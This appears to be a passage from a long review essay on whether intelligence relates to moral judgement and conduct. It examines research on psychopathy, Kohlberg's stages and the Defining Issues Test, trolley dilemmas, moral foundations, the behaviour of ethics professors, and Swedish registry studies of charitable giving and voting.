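The studies behind the overall figure disagree a lot. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues estimate that 83 per cent of the variation in the results for psychopathy reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, and they could not find a consistent reason for it. When Michels pooled the original data from seven studies, with 966 people, the correlation was -.32, although it was about -.1 in most of the separate studies. He suggests that the separate correlations were weaker because each study covered too narrow a range of people. But the pooled figure could also reflect differences between the groups. If one study recruited violent offenders with little schooling and another recruited less psychopathic people with more schooling, pooling them would produce a negative correlation even if there were none within either group.

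Prison samples can also distort the correlation. If people tend to end up in prison because they are either very callous or not clever enough to avoid arrest, any negative link will look weaker among prisoners than it is in the general population. The true correlation could therefore be somewhat more negative than -.07, though probably not enough to make clever psychopaths rare.

### Whether psychopaths refute moral rationalism

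Philosophers have used psychopaths to test moral rationalism, the view that moral judgement comes from reason. If psychopaths reason as well as other people do, it is hard to see how reason could explain why other people are moral.

The American philosopher Shaun Nichols made two arguments of this kind in 2002. The first is about what moral words mean. He told students about a psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, and asked whether he really understands that it is wrong. Most said he does. Their answer counts against motivational internalism, at least as an account of how ordinary people use the word "wrong", though the students could be mistaken about what understanding a moral claim requires.

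Nichols's second argument is about how people come to make moral judgements:

1. If moral judgement came from reason alone, anyone who reasoned normally would make normal moral judgements.
2. Psychopaths reason normally.
3. Psychopaths do not make normal moral judgements.
4. Moral judgement must therefore depend on something besides reason. Emotion is the likeliest candidate, because that is where psychopaths most obviously differ from other people.

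His evidence for the third premise was an experiment on the difference between moral and conventional rules. Even young children usually say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths in secure hospitals and ten other patients similar questions. The psychopaths did not draw the distinction. Unexpectedly, they treated conventional rules like moral ones, saying that breaking either would be wrong even with permission. Blair suspected that they said this because they wanted to seem reformed.

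Nichols's two arguments are hard to reconcile. In the first, the psychopath understands that hurting people is wrong, and in the second his moral judgement is defective. Both could be true if he has a partial grasp of morality, but then his case is weaker evidence for either conclusion.

Two philosophers replied by rejecting the second premise. Jeanette Kennett argued that reasoning well includes having lasting ends and seeing that they give one reasons tomorrow as well as today. Psychopaths often lack such ends. A psychopath may spend months earning early release from prison and then lose it over a trivial argument. Kennett also pointed to autistic people, many of whom find it hard to tell what others are feeling but care a great deal about fairness and doing their duty. She thought this concern comes from respect for reasons rather than empathy. Nichols's defenders can answer that autistic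 people often feel distress for someone once they realise the person is suffering.

Heidi Maibom argued in 2005 that psychopaths are bad even at choosing means to their own ends. There is good evidence that they often are. In a 1987 study, prisoners played a card game for money in which the odds steadily got worse. The psychopaths kept playing longer than the others and lost more. If Maibom is right, psychopaths do not combine perfect reasoning with a lack of morals, and premise 2 is false.

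However, the psychopaths in that study did about as well as the other prisoners when they had to wait five seconds before each choice. They seem to have been able to reason about the game but to have done so only when something slowed them down. A five-second pause seems very unlikely to also make a psychopath care about his victims.

Kennett and Maibom show that the typical psychopath is not a perfect reasoner. But a rationalist also has to show that better reasoning would make him good, and it might only make him more patient when he commits fraud. The solicitor, who has planned his thefts carefully for years and always looks before he acts, is a much harder case for Kennett and Maibom. We can learn little about people like him from psychopaths in prison, because those are the ones the police caught.

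The third premise may be false, which is a more direct problem for everyone in this debate. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues repeated the test of moral and conventional rules with 109 prisoners. To stop the prisoners from calling everything wrong to make a good impression, the researchers told them how many of the acts were wrong even without any rule against them, and asked which ones those were. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well overall as those with low scores, but some facets of psychopathy predicted performance, and so did IQ.

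If this result is right, Nichols's second argument loses its main evidence. Kennett's and Maibom's accounts are also weaker, because there is less of a failure in moral judgement for bad reasoning to explain. Psychopaths still do not act on what they know, which is closer to Nichols's first argument and to the solicitor who says that theft is wrong but doesn't mind. An internalist can still say, as Hare did, that the prisoners only know which acts other people call wrong. The sorting task can't rule this out, since a prisoner could do it perfectly just by remembering what his mother told him off for.

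### The Nuremberg defendants

People can do evil on a large scale without having brain damage or low intelligence. While the leading Nazis were awaiting trial at Nuremberg in 1945, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 of them a German version of an IQ test. Hjalmar Schacht, the former head of the central bank, scored 143 and Hermann Göring 138. The lowest score was 106, for Julius Streicher, who had published a violently antisemitic newspaper. The average was 128, and most of the men scored higher than about 95% of people.

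The scores show that it isn't only stupid people who take part in atrocities, but they don't show whether intelligence makes people more or less likely to do so. Men who run ministries and armies are usually intelligent, so the defendants should be compared with ministers and generals elsewhere. Some of the scores may also be slightly too high. Gilbert had to adapt a test designed for Americans, and because the test adjusts for age, a 68-year-old like Schacht needed fewer correct answers than a younger man to get the same IQ. The court acquitted three of the defendants, including Schacht.

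Nobody measured the defendants' moral judgement or motivation in any comparable way. Gilbert and the prison's psychiatrist, Douglas Kelley, disagreed even about whether the men were psychologically abnormal. Some may have known they were doing wrong and not cared, while others had probably convinced themselves they were right.

### Moral concern in people with low intelligence

The other half of a double dissociation would be a person with a very low IQ and normal concern for others, like the kind neighbour. Most people who have known someone with an intellectual disability will find this easy to believe, but researchers have hardly studied it. They have more often studied how maturely people with intellectual disabilities reason about moral dilemmas. People with these disabilities score lower on average, as we would expect when the test consists of explaining one's reasons aloud.

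A few experiments have tested concern for others directly. In 2003, Connie Kasari and colleagues had an experimenter pretend to hurt herself in front of children with Down syndrome, most of whom have an intellectual disability. These children looked at her more and offered more comfort than either children with other intellectual disabilities or typical children at the same stage of mental development. But when they heard stories about other people's troubles, they were less likely to say they shared the character's feelings. Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan also had an experimenter pretend to be hurt, this time in front of children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually causes intellectual disability and makes people unusually sociable. These children showed more concern than children with a different genetic condition and similar IQs.

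These children noticed that someone was hurt and wanted to help, so two of Rest's components, sensitivity and motivation, seem to have been working. This casts doubt on the idea that concern for others requires an average IQ, but we know much less about these children than about EVR. The studies were small, the participants were children, and comforting someone who is crying in front of you is one of the easiest moral tasks and requires no sacrifice. The concern may have come from the particular genetic conditions, which affect sociability as well as intelligence, and children with Williams syndrome are often just as warm towards strangers they ought to avoid. Aristotle would call this natural virtue. To learn more, researchers would need to follow adults with low IQs over several years and see whether they keep their promises, notice when a friend is in difficulty and help when it is inconvenient.

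## Intelligence and moral judgement

Deciding whether to report a friend's fraud takes much more reasoning than comforting someone who is crying, so we might expect intelligence to help more with it. Whether psychologists find that it does depends on how they measure moral judgement. More intelligent people do better on the best-known test, which scores people on the reasons they find important. When researchers look instead at which option people choose or which values they hold, the link with intelligence is either absent or hard to interpret.

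### Kohlberg's stages

In the 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing boys in Chicago about moral dilemmas. The most famous is one that Saver and Damasio later gave to EVR, in which a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg was less interested in whether a boy thought Heinz should steal it than in the reasons he gave. He sorted these reasons into six stages, which the following answers illustrate:

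1. Avoiding punishment: Heinz shouldn't steal, because he would go to prison.
2. Getting something in return: he should steal if he wants his wife around to look after him.
3. Living up to what people close to him expect: a loving husband would steal it.
4. Upholding the law: if everyone with a good excuse broke the law, nobody could rely on it.
5. Rights that a whole society could agree on: laws exist to protect people, and a woman's right to live comes before a chemist's right to his stock.
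6. Universal principles: he should do whatever he would think right if he might turn out to be any of the people involved.

Kohlberg believed that people go through the stages in this order and that few adults get past the fourth. He followed the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget in thinking that each stage takes more complex reasoning than the one before. At stage 2 a child has to keep two people's wishes in mind, while someone at stage 4 has to consider the needs of a whole society. So Kohlberg regarded logical ability as necessary for the later stages but not sufficient, since a brilliant lawyer could still judge right and wrong only by whether he would be punished.

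Some link with intelligence is therefore built into the scale. Kohlberg also assumed that later stages are better, a philosophical claim he could not confirm by observation. A woman who hides her brother from the police because he is her brother would score at stage 3, even if we think she is right. Many philosophers and psychologists criticised the theory. In response, *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) revised it but kept its core assumptions.

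### How the Defining Issues Test works

Trained raters have to score Kohlberg's interviews, and articulate people have an advantage in them. In the 1970s James Rest devised a written alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). The original version has six dilemmas, including Heinz's. After saying what Heinz should do, the participant reads 12 questions that someone might ask about the case. One is whether a loving husband would naturally steal for his wife, and another is what values should govern how people treat each other. The participant rates how important each question is and then ranks the top four. A few questions sound impressive but mean nothing, to catch people who just pick the grandest words.

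The question a participant ranks first gets 4 points, and the next three get 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 10 points per dilemma and 60 across the six dilemmas. The P score (P stands for "principled") is the percentage of these points that go to questions from stages 5 and 6. Suppose a participant ranks a stage 5 question first and a stage 6 question third in every dilemma, and lower-stage questions second and fourth. The stage 5 and 6 questions get 4 + 2 = 6 of the 10 points each time, so her P score is 60. Her score does not depend on whether she thinks Heinz should steal the drug.

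In Rest's samples, P scores averaged about 22 among pupils in their early teens, about 42 among college students, and about 65 among graduate students in moral philosophy and political science. Rest, Thoma and Narvaez write that researchers relied on the P score for more than 20 years while looking for something better. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) introduced a shorter test with updated dilemmas and a new way of calculating the score.

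### Whether the test measures more than verbal ability

Rest reported in 1979 that P scores mostly had correlations of .2 to .5 with tests of intelligence, aptitude and school achievement. With correlations of that size, the more intelligent of two people would have the higher P score 56 to 67 per cent of the time. This is one of the stronger links between intelligence and anything moral, but it may partly reflect how well people read.

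The psychologist David Lykken had asked whether the Defining Issues Test (DIT) measured anything except verbal ability. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) investigated this in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?* by testing two groups of adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent for intellectual ability. They scored higher than others their age and even college freshmen four or five years older. But their advantage seemed to come from their verbal ability and not from any of the other traits measured, so the researchers found no support for the claim that the DIT measures something distinct from verbal ability.

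This correlation could be a flaw in the test. A teenager with a large vocabulary may simply find it easier to tell a serious question about values from an empty phrase. It could also show that verbal ability helps people develop moral understanding, since the same teenager may have read more novels and newspapers than her classmates and so thought harder about other people's rights.

Thoma, Rest and two colleagues replied in 1999 that DIT scores still predict other things, such as people's views on public issues, even after adjustment for verbal ability. Evidence from teaching is probably more persuasive. In 1985 Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma combined 55 studies of moral education and found that programmes based on discussing dilemmas raised DIT scores by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. A term of discussion seems unlikely to have improved students' vocabulary by that much, although they may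 have learned what sort of answer their teachers admired.

Another criticism is that the DIT measures politics. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and two colleagues asked students to answer as a left-wing radical would, and the conservatives and moderates scored higher than when they answered as themselves. These students had probably understood the higher-stage arguments all along, since they could choose them on request. Defenders can say that the students only recognised the language that radicals use. But the DIT probably measures both whether people understand abstract moral arguments and whether they like them, and intelligence is more likely to help with understanding.

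### Gifted children and everyday wrongdoing

Much of the other evidence that intelligent people reason better about morality comes from studies of gifted children. *Intelligence and Moral Development* criticises these studies for equating giftedness with intelligence. A school may call a child gifted because she is good at music, or because her teacher nominated her for a summer camp. Teachers' nominations also depend partly on a child's family background and how hard she works. If children in a gifted programme reason well about morality, the cause could be their conscientiousness or their parents' education.

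The reviewers also describe results that don't fit a simple link between intelligence and moral judgement. In 1993 Narvaez compared middle-school pupils of different academic ability. The most able tended to have higher DIT scores, but ability did not predict the scores consistently. This roughly fits Kohlberg's view that reasoning ability is necessary but not sufficient for advanced moral judgement. In a 1956 study by Shumsky, highly intelligent children did better than children of average intelligence on two of the four parts of an interview about moral judgement. But on the same two parts, older children of average intelligence did better than younger, highly intelligent ones.

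Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, avoided some of these problems by giving every child an intelligence test. They recruited 129 German children aged about six to eight, just over half of them from programmes for the gifted. The gifted group had an average IQ of 122 and the others 112, but the scores overlapped considerably, so the "gifted" label was only a rough guide to intelligence.

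The children heard four stories about ordinary bad behaviour: refusing to share with a needy child, stealing sweets, hiding someone's belongings and picking on someone. All 129 said every act was wrong. The researchers then asked the children how they would feel if they had done these things themselves, and why. A child who said she would feel good scored 0 for moral motivation. One who said she would feel bad because the teacher might find out scored 1, and one who said she would feel bad because the other child would be hurt scored 2. About a quarter of the children said they would feel good about hiding someone's belongings, even though they had called it wrong.

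Moral motivation correlated only .04 with intelligence, and a similar measure of guilt correlated -.03. More intelligent children were also no more likely to give moral reasons why the acts were wrong. This suggests that some of the earlier results depended on the difficulty of the dilemmas. Deciding whether to share is a much more familiar problem for seven-year-olds than choosing between property rights and a human life.

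The study can't rule out a weak link between intelligence and moral motivation. With 125 complete sets of answers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about -.14 to .21. Moral motivation scores also did not rise with age, which is strange for a measure of moral development, though the oldest child was only two and a half years older than the youngest. *Intelligence and Moral Development* objects that the researchers interviewed some children at home and others at school, where distractions may have differed. Because the intelligence test used only pictures, it could not show whether verbal ability matters. Beißert and Hasselhorn suggest that most children of this age may already have the minimum intelligence that everyday moral situations require, and that researchers should study children with lower intelligence scores.

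### Intelligence and sacrificial dilemmas

The DIT scores only people's reasons, whereas research on sacrificial dilemmas looks only at their decisions. In these dilemmas someone can save several people only by killing or seriously harming one, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that is about to hit five others. A consequentialist says we should do whatever has the best outcome, which here seems to mean pushing him. A deontologist says that some acts are wrong even when they have better outcomes, and that killing an innocent man is one of them.

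The American psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that two mental processes compete when we think about such cases. A quick emotional reaction makes us reluctant to push, while slower, deliberate reasoning leads us to favour saving the larger number. If he is right, people who are better at reasoning might be more willing to push.

Researchers have often tested this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. In a 2012 study of 41 people, those who did well on the puzzles were more likely to make the outcome-based choice (r = .39). Later studies, with between 246 and 316 participants, found correlations of .15, .00 and .08. Solving the puzzles takes both intelligence and the willingness to doubt one's first answer, so the test can't show which of the two matters.

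In *Bright mind, moral mind?* (2019), Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues measured intelligence directly in three studies with 675 participants. In the first two, Belgian students had 12 minutes to solve as many of 45 logic problems as they could. In the third, North Americans took a ten-word vocabulary test. Participants in the first and third studies rated how appropriate each option was in ten sacrificial dilemmas.

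The second study used pairs of cases to separate a concern for outcomes from a general willingness to hurt people. In one pair, participants judged whether it is acceptable to torture someone to stop a bomb from going off, and whether it is acceptable to torture someone to stop him vandalising a bus stop. A person who says yes to both is not weighing outcomes, because the second act does more harm than good.

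Across the three studies, the correlation between intelligence and outcome-based judgement was -.02. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 7.2 times more probable if there was no link than if there was a positive link of the size they thought plausible beforehand. Under other reasonable assumptions about that size, the figure ranged from 2.7 to about 200. All of these values favour no link, but 2.7 is weak evidence.

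The average may also hide a real link in some groups, because the three correlations differed by more than chance would normally produce. Two of the samples were university students, whose intelligence varies less than the general population's, which could make a link harder to detect. Bostyn and colleagues infer that any link between reasoning and outcome-based choices comes from people's motivation to think, not their ability. But they didn't measure that motivation, and earlier evidence for its role is mixed.

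To tell whether intelligent people are better at moral judgement, we would first need to know which choices are right, and professional philosophers disagree about that. In a large 2020 survey, 63 per cent of philosophers favoured diverting a trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 22 per cent favoured pushing a man off a footbridge to save five. If intelligent people had been more willing to push the man, a consequentialist could have seen this as wisdom and a deontologist as a rationalisation of killing.

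People can also make the same choice for different reasons. One person may push the man because she cares about the five, and another because killing doesn't bother him. People who feel more concern for others are somewhat less willing to approve of the sacrifice, apparently because they find the act itself horrible. Patients with damage like EVR's are more willing to approve of it. So someone who scores high on outcome-based judgement has not necessarily thought carefully about everyone's welfare. Bostyn and colleagues point out that intelligence might still be related to other parts of consequentialist morality, such as giving strangers' interests the same weight as one's own.

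### Intelligence and moral values

The current version of moral foundations theory sorts people's moral intuitions into six foundations: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. Care and equality are called "individualizing" foundations because they concern the treatment of individuals. The other four are called "binding" foundations because they hold groups together.

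*Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (2025), by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates, describes two studies of 1,320 people in total. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 463 people in the first study answered a questionnaire about the six moral foundations and took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second study, 857 others did both in one session, after the researchers publicly recorded their predictions.

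More intelligent people endorsed all six moral foundations less strongly. The links with general intelligence were -.24 and -.25 for the binding foundations and -.19 and -.18 for the individualizing ones. Zakharin and Bates think that intelligence may suppress moral intuitions, perhaps because analytical people react less emotionally or accept fewer values without question. They also accept that the cause could run the other way, if people with weak moral intuitions are drawn to intellectual pursuits.

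A much larger Australian study, Anglim and Marty's *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (2024), seems to contradict this. It used data from 15,552 adults who took intelligence tests and a values questionnaire as part of a job application. More intelligent applicants put more value on benevolence (helping the people close to them), universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and thinking for themselves, and less on security, tradition and conformity.

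Both studies found that more intelligent people care less about tradition and authority, so the conflict is mainly over concern for others. One possible explanation is response style, the habit of agreeing or disagreeing with statements regardless of their content. Surveys have often found that less educated people agree more readily. If less intelligent people tick "describes me very well" more often whatever the statement, they will score higher on all six foundations even if they care no more than anyone else.

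*The costs of ideological prosociality* describes a correction for this recommended by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values Anglim and Marty used. Researchers subtract a person's average rating across all the values from each of that person's ratings. Suppose one man rates care at 4.5 and averages 4.4 across all the values, while another rates care at 4.1 and averages 3.5. The first gives care the higher rating, but the second rates it further above his average (0.6 against 0.1). The corrected scores therefore measure how much priority someone gives a value over his others, not how strongly he holds it.

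We can apply a rough version of the correction to the British results. The first study's estimates imply that someone one standard deviation more intelligent scores .19 of a standard deviation lower on care and equality and .24 lower on the other four foundations, which averages to about .22 lower across all six. Subtracting that average leaves him about .03 higher on care and equality. The second study gives about .05. These figures assume that people's scores vary equally on all six foundations, but they show that the British data could produce a weak positive link if researchers scored the data as priorities.

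The correction also makes each person's scores add up to zero, so intelligent people can't score lower than others on every value. If Anglim and Marty scored their questionnaire as Schwartz recommends, they could not have found the British pattern even if it existed in their sample.

Response style and scoring could therefore explain the conflict, but other differences between the studies could too. Job applicants have a reason to present themselves as kind, and intelligent ones may be better at guessing what an employer wants. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that all the links in the Australian study were weak, and that those with benevolence and universalism came entirely from crystallised intelligence. People may pick up these values along with their vocabulary, at school or university. *Intelligence predicts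 progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar result for social attitudes. People with high childhood intelligence tended to become more progressive, but this depended heavily on whether they went to college. To settle the matter, researchers would need to give both questionnaires to the same people and score the answers both ways.

The correction can also remove real differences. A woman who is devoted to her friends, her country and her church will lose points because she cares about all of them. And a low score on a moral foundation does not always mean someone is less good. One of the equality questions, for example, is whether the world would be better if everyone earned the same, and a kind person could easily say no.

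### From judgement to action

Even if intelligent people judge moral questions better, they may not act on their judgements. In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies that had measured both moral reasoning and behaviour, and 57 of them reported a positive link. The evidence was stronger for some kinds of behaviour than others. Delinquents usually reasoned at lower stages than other young people, but the results for honesty were mixed. Counting positive results also doesn't measure how strong the link is.

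In 2006 Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined the effect sizes from 50 studies and found that juvenile delinquents' moral judgement was about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower than that of other people their age. If we picked one delinquent and one non-delinquent at random, the non-delinquent would have the higher score about 70 per cent of the time. The difference remained after the researchers took intelligence into account. But some of the delinquents were in institutions, where life may encourage people to think about punishment, so their reasoning may have been partly a result of their crimes.

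Outside studies of delinquency, the link between DIT scores and behaviour is usually weaker, with correlations of around .3. Blasi thought that moral identity, or how much being a good person matters to someone's sense of who they are, had to connect judgement to action. In 2016 Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies of moral identity and found that it correlated with moral behaviour at only .22. Researchers therefore can't predict conduct well from either what people think is right or how much they say they care about it.

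If intelligence correlates with moral judgement at .3, moral judgement correlates with behaviour at .3, and intelligence affects behaviour only through moral judgement, then intelligence would correlate very weakly with behaviour, at .3 × .3 = .09. The more intelligent of two people would then behave better about 53 per cent of the time.

Ethics professors think about right and wrong for a living, and other professors are presumably about as intelligent, so comparing the two groups shows whether skill in moral reasoning itself affects behaviour. The American philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust made many such comparisons. Schwitzgebel first found that fairly obscure ethics books, the kind that mostly specialists borrow, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from libraries than similar books in other areas of philosophy. In later studies, ethicists were no more likely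 to vote than other professors, and no less likely to talk during conference presentations or slam the door when leaving.

In 2014 Schwitzgebel and Rust published a survey of professors in five American states. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the non-philosophers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ethicists were also no better at answering emails that appeared to come from students.

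In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a repeat of the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again the ethicists behaved no better on most questions. The exception was eating meat, which the ethicists condemned more often and said they did less.

None of these studies measured serious wrongdoing, and people who answer surveys about their own morals may not be typical. Ethicists might also have behaved worse if they had studied something else, since some people may be drawn to ethics because they find it hard to be good. Schwitzgebel suggests instead that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. A professor who concludes that eating meat is wrong, and then sees her colleagues order steak, may decide that she needn't be better than they are.

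Assigning students to study ethics at random avoids the problem of who chooses to study it. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned students in large philosophy classes to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. They then checked receipts from campus restaurants. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that had studied meat and stayed the same in the other group. So moral arguments can change what people do, at least for a few weeks and when they have to give up little.

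## Intelligence and giving, honesty and crime

If intelligence affected conduct only by improving moral judgement, we would expect it to correlate with good behaviour at about .09. To find the actual correlation, researchers have to compare people's intelligence test scores with their behaviour.

Early psychologists relied heavily on other people's opinions. In 1935 the American psychologist Clara Chassell published a compendium of evidence from psychology, criminology and sociology, and concluded that morality and intellect go together, though not closely. Much of this evidence came from teachers' ratings of their pupils, or from testing people in prisons and reformatories. A year later Edward Thorndike compared the intellect and morality of European rulers, using ratings based on historical accounts, and found a positive link. But someone who admires a ruler's intellect may also judge his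 morals more generously. Thorndike knew about this problem, which psychologists now call the halo effect. In 1920 he had noticed that army officers who thought a man intelligent also tended to praise his physique and character.

Official records largely avoid the halo effect, because a clerk who records a donation or a vote doesn't know the person's intelligence test score.

### Giving, voting and cars in Sweden

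The largest study of this kind is *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, by the Swedish economists Elinder and Erixson (2025). It linked the test scores of 1.2 million Swedes to records of what they did decades later. Almost all of them were men born between 1951 and 1979, who took the test at 18 or 19 when they enlisted for compulsory military service. The test covered logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, and was scored from 1 (an IQ below 76) to 9 (above 126). The men had reason to try hard because better scores led to better postings.

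The working paper by Elinder and Erixson describes three kinds of behaviour:

- giving at least 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity at least once between 2012 and 2015
- voting in the 2009 election to the European Parliament
- living in a household that owned a car running on ethanol, gas, biodiesel or electricity at some time between 2007 and 2015

Men who scored one standard deviation higher were 41 per cent more likely to give, 30 per cent more likely to vote and 14 per cent more likely to have an eco-friendly car. The published figures are 40, 31 and 14 per cent.

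These percentages are relative, so they make the effects sound larger than they are. Giving rose by 7.1 percentage points, and if that is 41 per cent of the starting figure, about 17 per cent of men gave to begin with. The same calculation for voting puts the starting turnout at about 43 per cent, slightly below the national turnout of 45.5 per cent. The table shows approximate values for all three.

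| Behaviour | Men of average ability | Men one standard deviation higher | Difference in points | Difference in points between twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 17% | 24% | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Voted | 43% | 56% | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 12% | 14% | 1.7 | 1.6 |

About three-quarters of the more able men in the table therefore made no recorded gift. The differences were much bigger at the extremes, with the highest-scoring men more than five times as likely to give as the lowest-scoring, and more than three times as likely to vote.

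As correlations, the figures are about .19 for giving, .26 for voting and .05 for cars. The first two are well above .09, so intelligence may affect these acts in ways other than through moral judgement, or something else may raise both intelligence and these acts. About 3,000 women who had volunteered for military service showed similar patterns for giving and voting, but no clear link for cars.

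### What comparing twins removes

Intelligent men are more likely to have had educated parents who voted and gave to charity. To deal with this confounding, Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of twin brothers and asked whether the twin with the higher test score was also more likely to give, vote or have an eco-friendly car. The brothers' scores differed by at least one point in 70 per cent of pairs. Twins grow up with the same parents in the same neighbourhood and usually attend the same school, so these cannot explain why one votes and the other doesn't. The researchers also adjusted for a psychologist's rating of each man's emotional stability, persistence and sense of responsibility.

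Between twins, ability one standard deviation higher went with a 26 per cent higher chance of giving, 11 per cent for voting and 13 per cent for cars. The difference in voting fell by more than 60 per cent, so men who vote may do so largely because of how they grew up. The difference in giving fell by much less. As correlations, both links are now only about .1.

The result for cars is doubtful. It was barely statistically significant in the working paper, and *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) reports that it was not significant in the published version, which used 5,786 pairs.

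The comparison removes only some of the influence of genes. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and quarter of birth, which doesn't show whether a pair is identical. Elinder, Erixson and Öhman, who later used the same enlistment records in *Cognitive ability, health policy, and the dynamics of COVID-19 vaccination* (2023), expect about half of same-sex pairs to be identical. The rest are fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other brothers. If some genes make people both more patient and better at tests, the fraternal twin who inherited more of them could score higher and be more willing to queue at a polling station, even if intelligence had no effect on voting.

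Identical twins can also differ in ways that affect both their intelligence and their behaviour. A difficult birth or serious illness, for example, may have lowered one twin's test score and made him less likely to vote. Elinder and Erixson accept that nobody has found a way to estimate the effect of intelligence without bias. Uppsala University was less careful in its press release about the study, *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*, which says the findings suggest that intelligence has a "direct and profound impact" on such behaviour.

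Higher income did not explain why more intelligent men gave more. Education explained part of the link in the published version. Schools may teach people to be good citizens, although Elinder (2019), in *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, describes a study that counts against this. Swedish municipalities adopted a longer primary education with more emphasis on citizenship at different times in the 1950s and 1960s. Its pupils became no more generous, tolerant or likely to vote than those in the old system. University could still have an effect that primary school does not.

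### Whether these acts show goodness

Elinder and Erixson do not claim that people give, vote or buy such cars mainly to help others. Buying such a car is the weakest evidence of a wish to help others, because a car that pollutes less can also save its owner money. Aspara, Luo and Dhar (2017), in *Effect of intelligence on consumers' responsiveness to a pro-environmental tax*, examined 140,000 cars that Finnish men acquired around the time Finland introduced a tax favouring low emissions. After the tax took effect, emissions fell more for cars acquired by more intelligent men, and numerical ability mattered more than verbal ability. These men may have been better at working out the savings.

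Voting takes little effort and brings the voter almost no personal benefit, so it may well show public spirit. But the records don't show whether someone voted to help refugees or to keep them out. Many people who stayed at home may also have cared about others but thought the European Parliament made no difference to them.

Giving money to charity is better evidence of concern for others, and it is hard to explain as showing off, since few people see a stranger's donations. But the register includes only gifts for which the donor gave the charity a personal identity number, and these made up 47 per cent of what the approved charities received. The rest came from bequests, organisations, and small or anonymous gifts from individuals. The register also omits help other than money, such as driving a neighbour to hospital, so some generous people may not appear in it at all.

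Less able men may also find it harder to give to charity or vote, even if they are just as willing to help. Elinder, Erixson and Öhman found evidence of a similar difficulty with COVID-19 vaccination, which protects other people as well as oneself. Among about 750,000 Swedish men, 91 per cent of those with the highest test score had their first dose within 90 days of becoming eligible, compared with 71 per cent of those with the lowest. In most of Sweden, people had to book their own appointments. The region of Uppsala instead sent everyone aged 50 and over a letter with a pre-booked appointment, and 90 per cent of the lowest-scoring men in their fifties there had the vaccine within 90 days.

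If low-scoring men had been slow to get vaccinated because they didn't care about infecting others, a letter with a time and place should not have changed their minds. The region did not choose at random who got a letter, so Uppsala may differ from the rest of Sweden in other ways. Still, much of the vaccination gap was probably due to how hard it was to decide and to book. Some of the gap in giving could have the same causes. Charities could test this by making it equally easy for everyone to give and seeing whether the gap closes.

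*Learning to give* compared brothers and sisters in a long-running study in Wisconsin and reports that people with more of the genetic variants associated with long schooling were more likely to have given blood and donated to charity. This makes it less likely that the Swedish result is peculiar to Sweden, but both results concern help given through organisations, not personal help such as sitting up at night with a sick friend.

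Elinder and Erixson also tried to measure concern for others more generally by matching 581 of the men to a survey in which they rated their own altruism. A man one standard deviation higher in ability rated himself 0.15 of a standard deviation higher in altruism. The link is weak and relies on self-ratings, and the survey's terms did not allow the researchers to check whether the men who called themselves altruistic had given any money.

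### Giving in the laboratory

Experimenters can give everybody the same money and the same choice, so that nobody is richer or finds it harder to give. In a dictator game, one player receives a sum such as £10 and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. In a public goods game, players choose how much to put into a shared pot. Suppose four people have £10 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. If everyone puts in all their money, each ends up with £20. But each pound a player puts in returns only 50p to him, so a player who keeps his £10 while the other three put in all of theirs ends up with £25.

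Elinder and Erixson list four studies in which more intelligent people were less generous, two that found no link and three in which they were more generous. The list is not quite right, because one of the negative studies used a Prisoner's Dilemma, a different game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, and one of the positive studies was a questionnaire. *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (Tyshko, 2020) reports that the questionnaire asked 518 Chinese students to describe their own behaviour. Without these two studies, the count is three negative, two with no link and two positive.

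The cost of a gift seems to explain some of the disagreement. Giovanni Ponti and Ismael Rodriguez-Lara gave people 24 decisions about how to divide money, and compared those who did well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem with those who gave the tempting wrong answers. The better reasoners cared less about equality when sharing cost them money, but they gave more than others when it cost them nothing. They could therefore look selfish or kind depending on which gifts we looked at.

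The measure of ability matters too. In a 2013 study by Chia-Ching Chen and colleagues, American students with higher scores on a maths admissions test gave more in a dictator game, but students with higher grades gave less.

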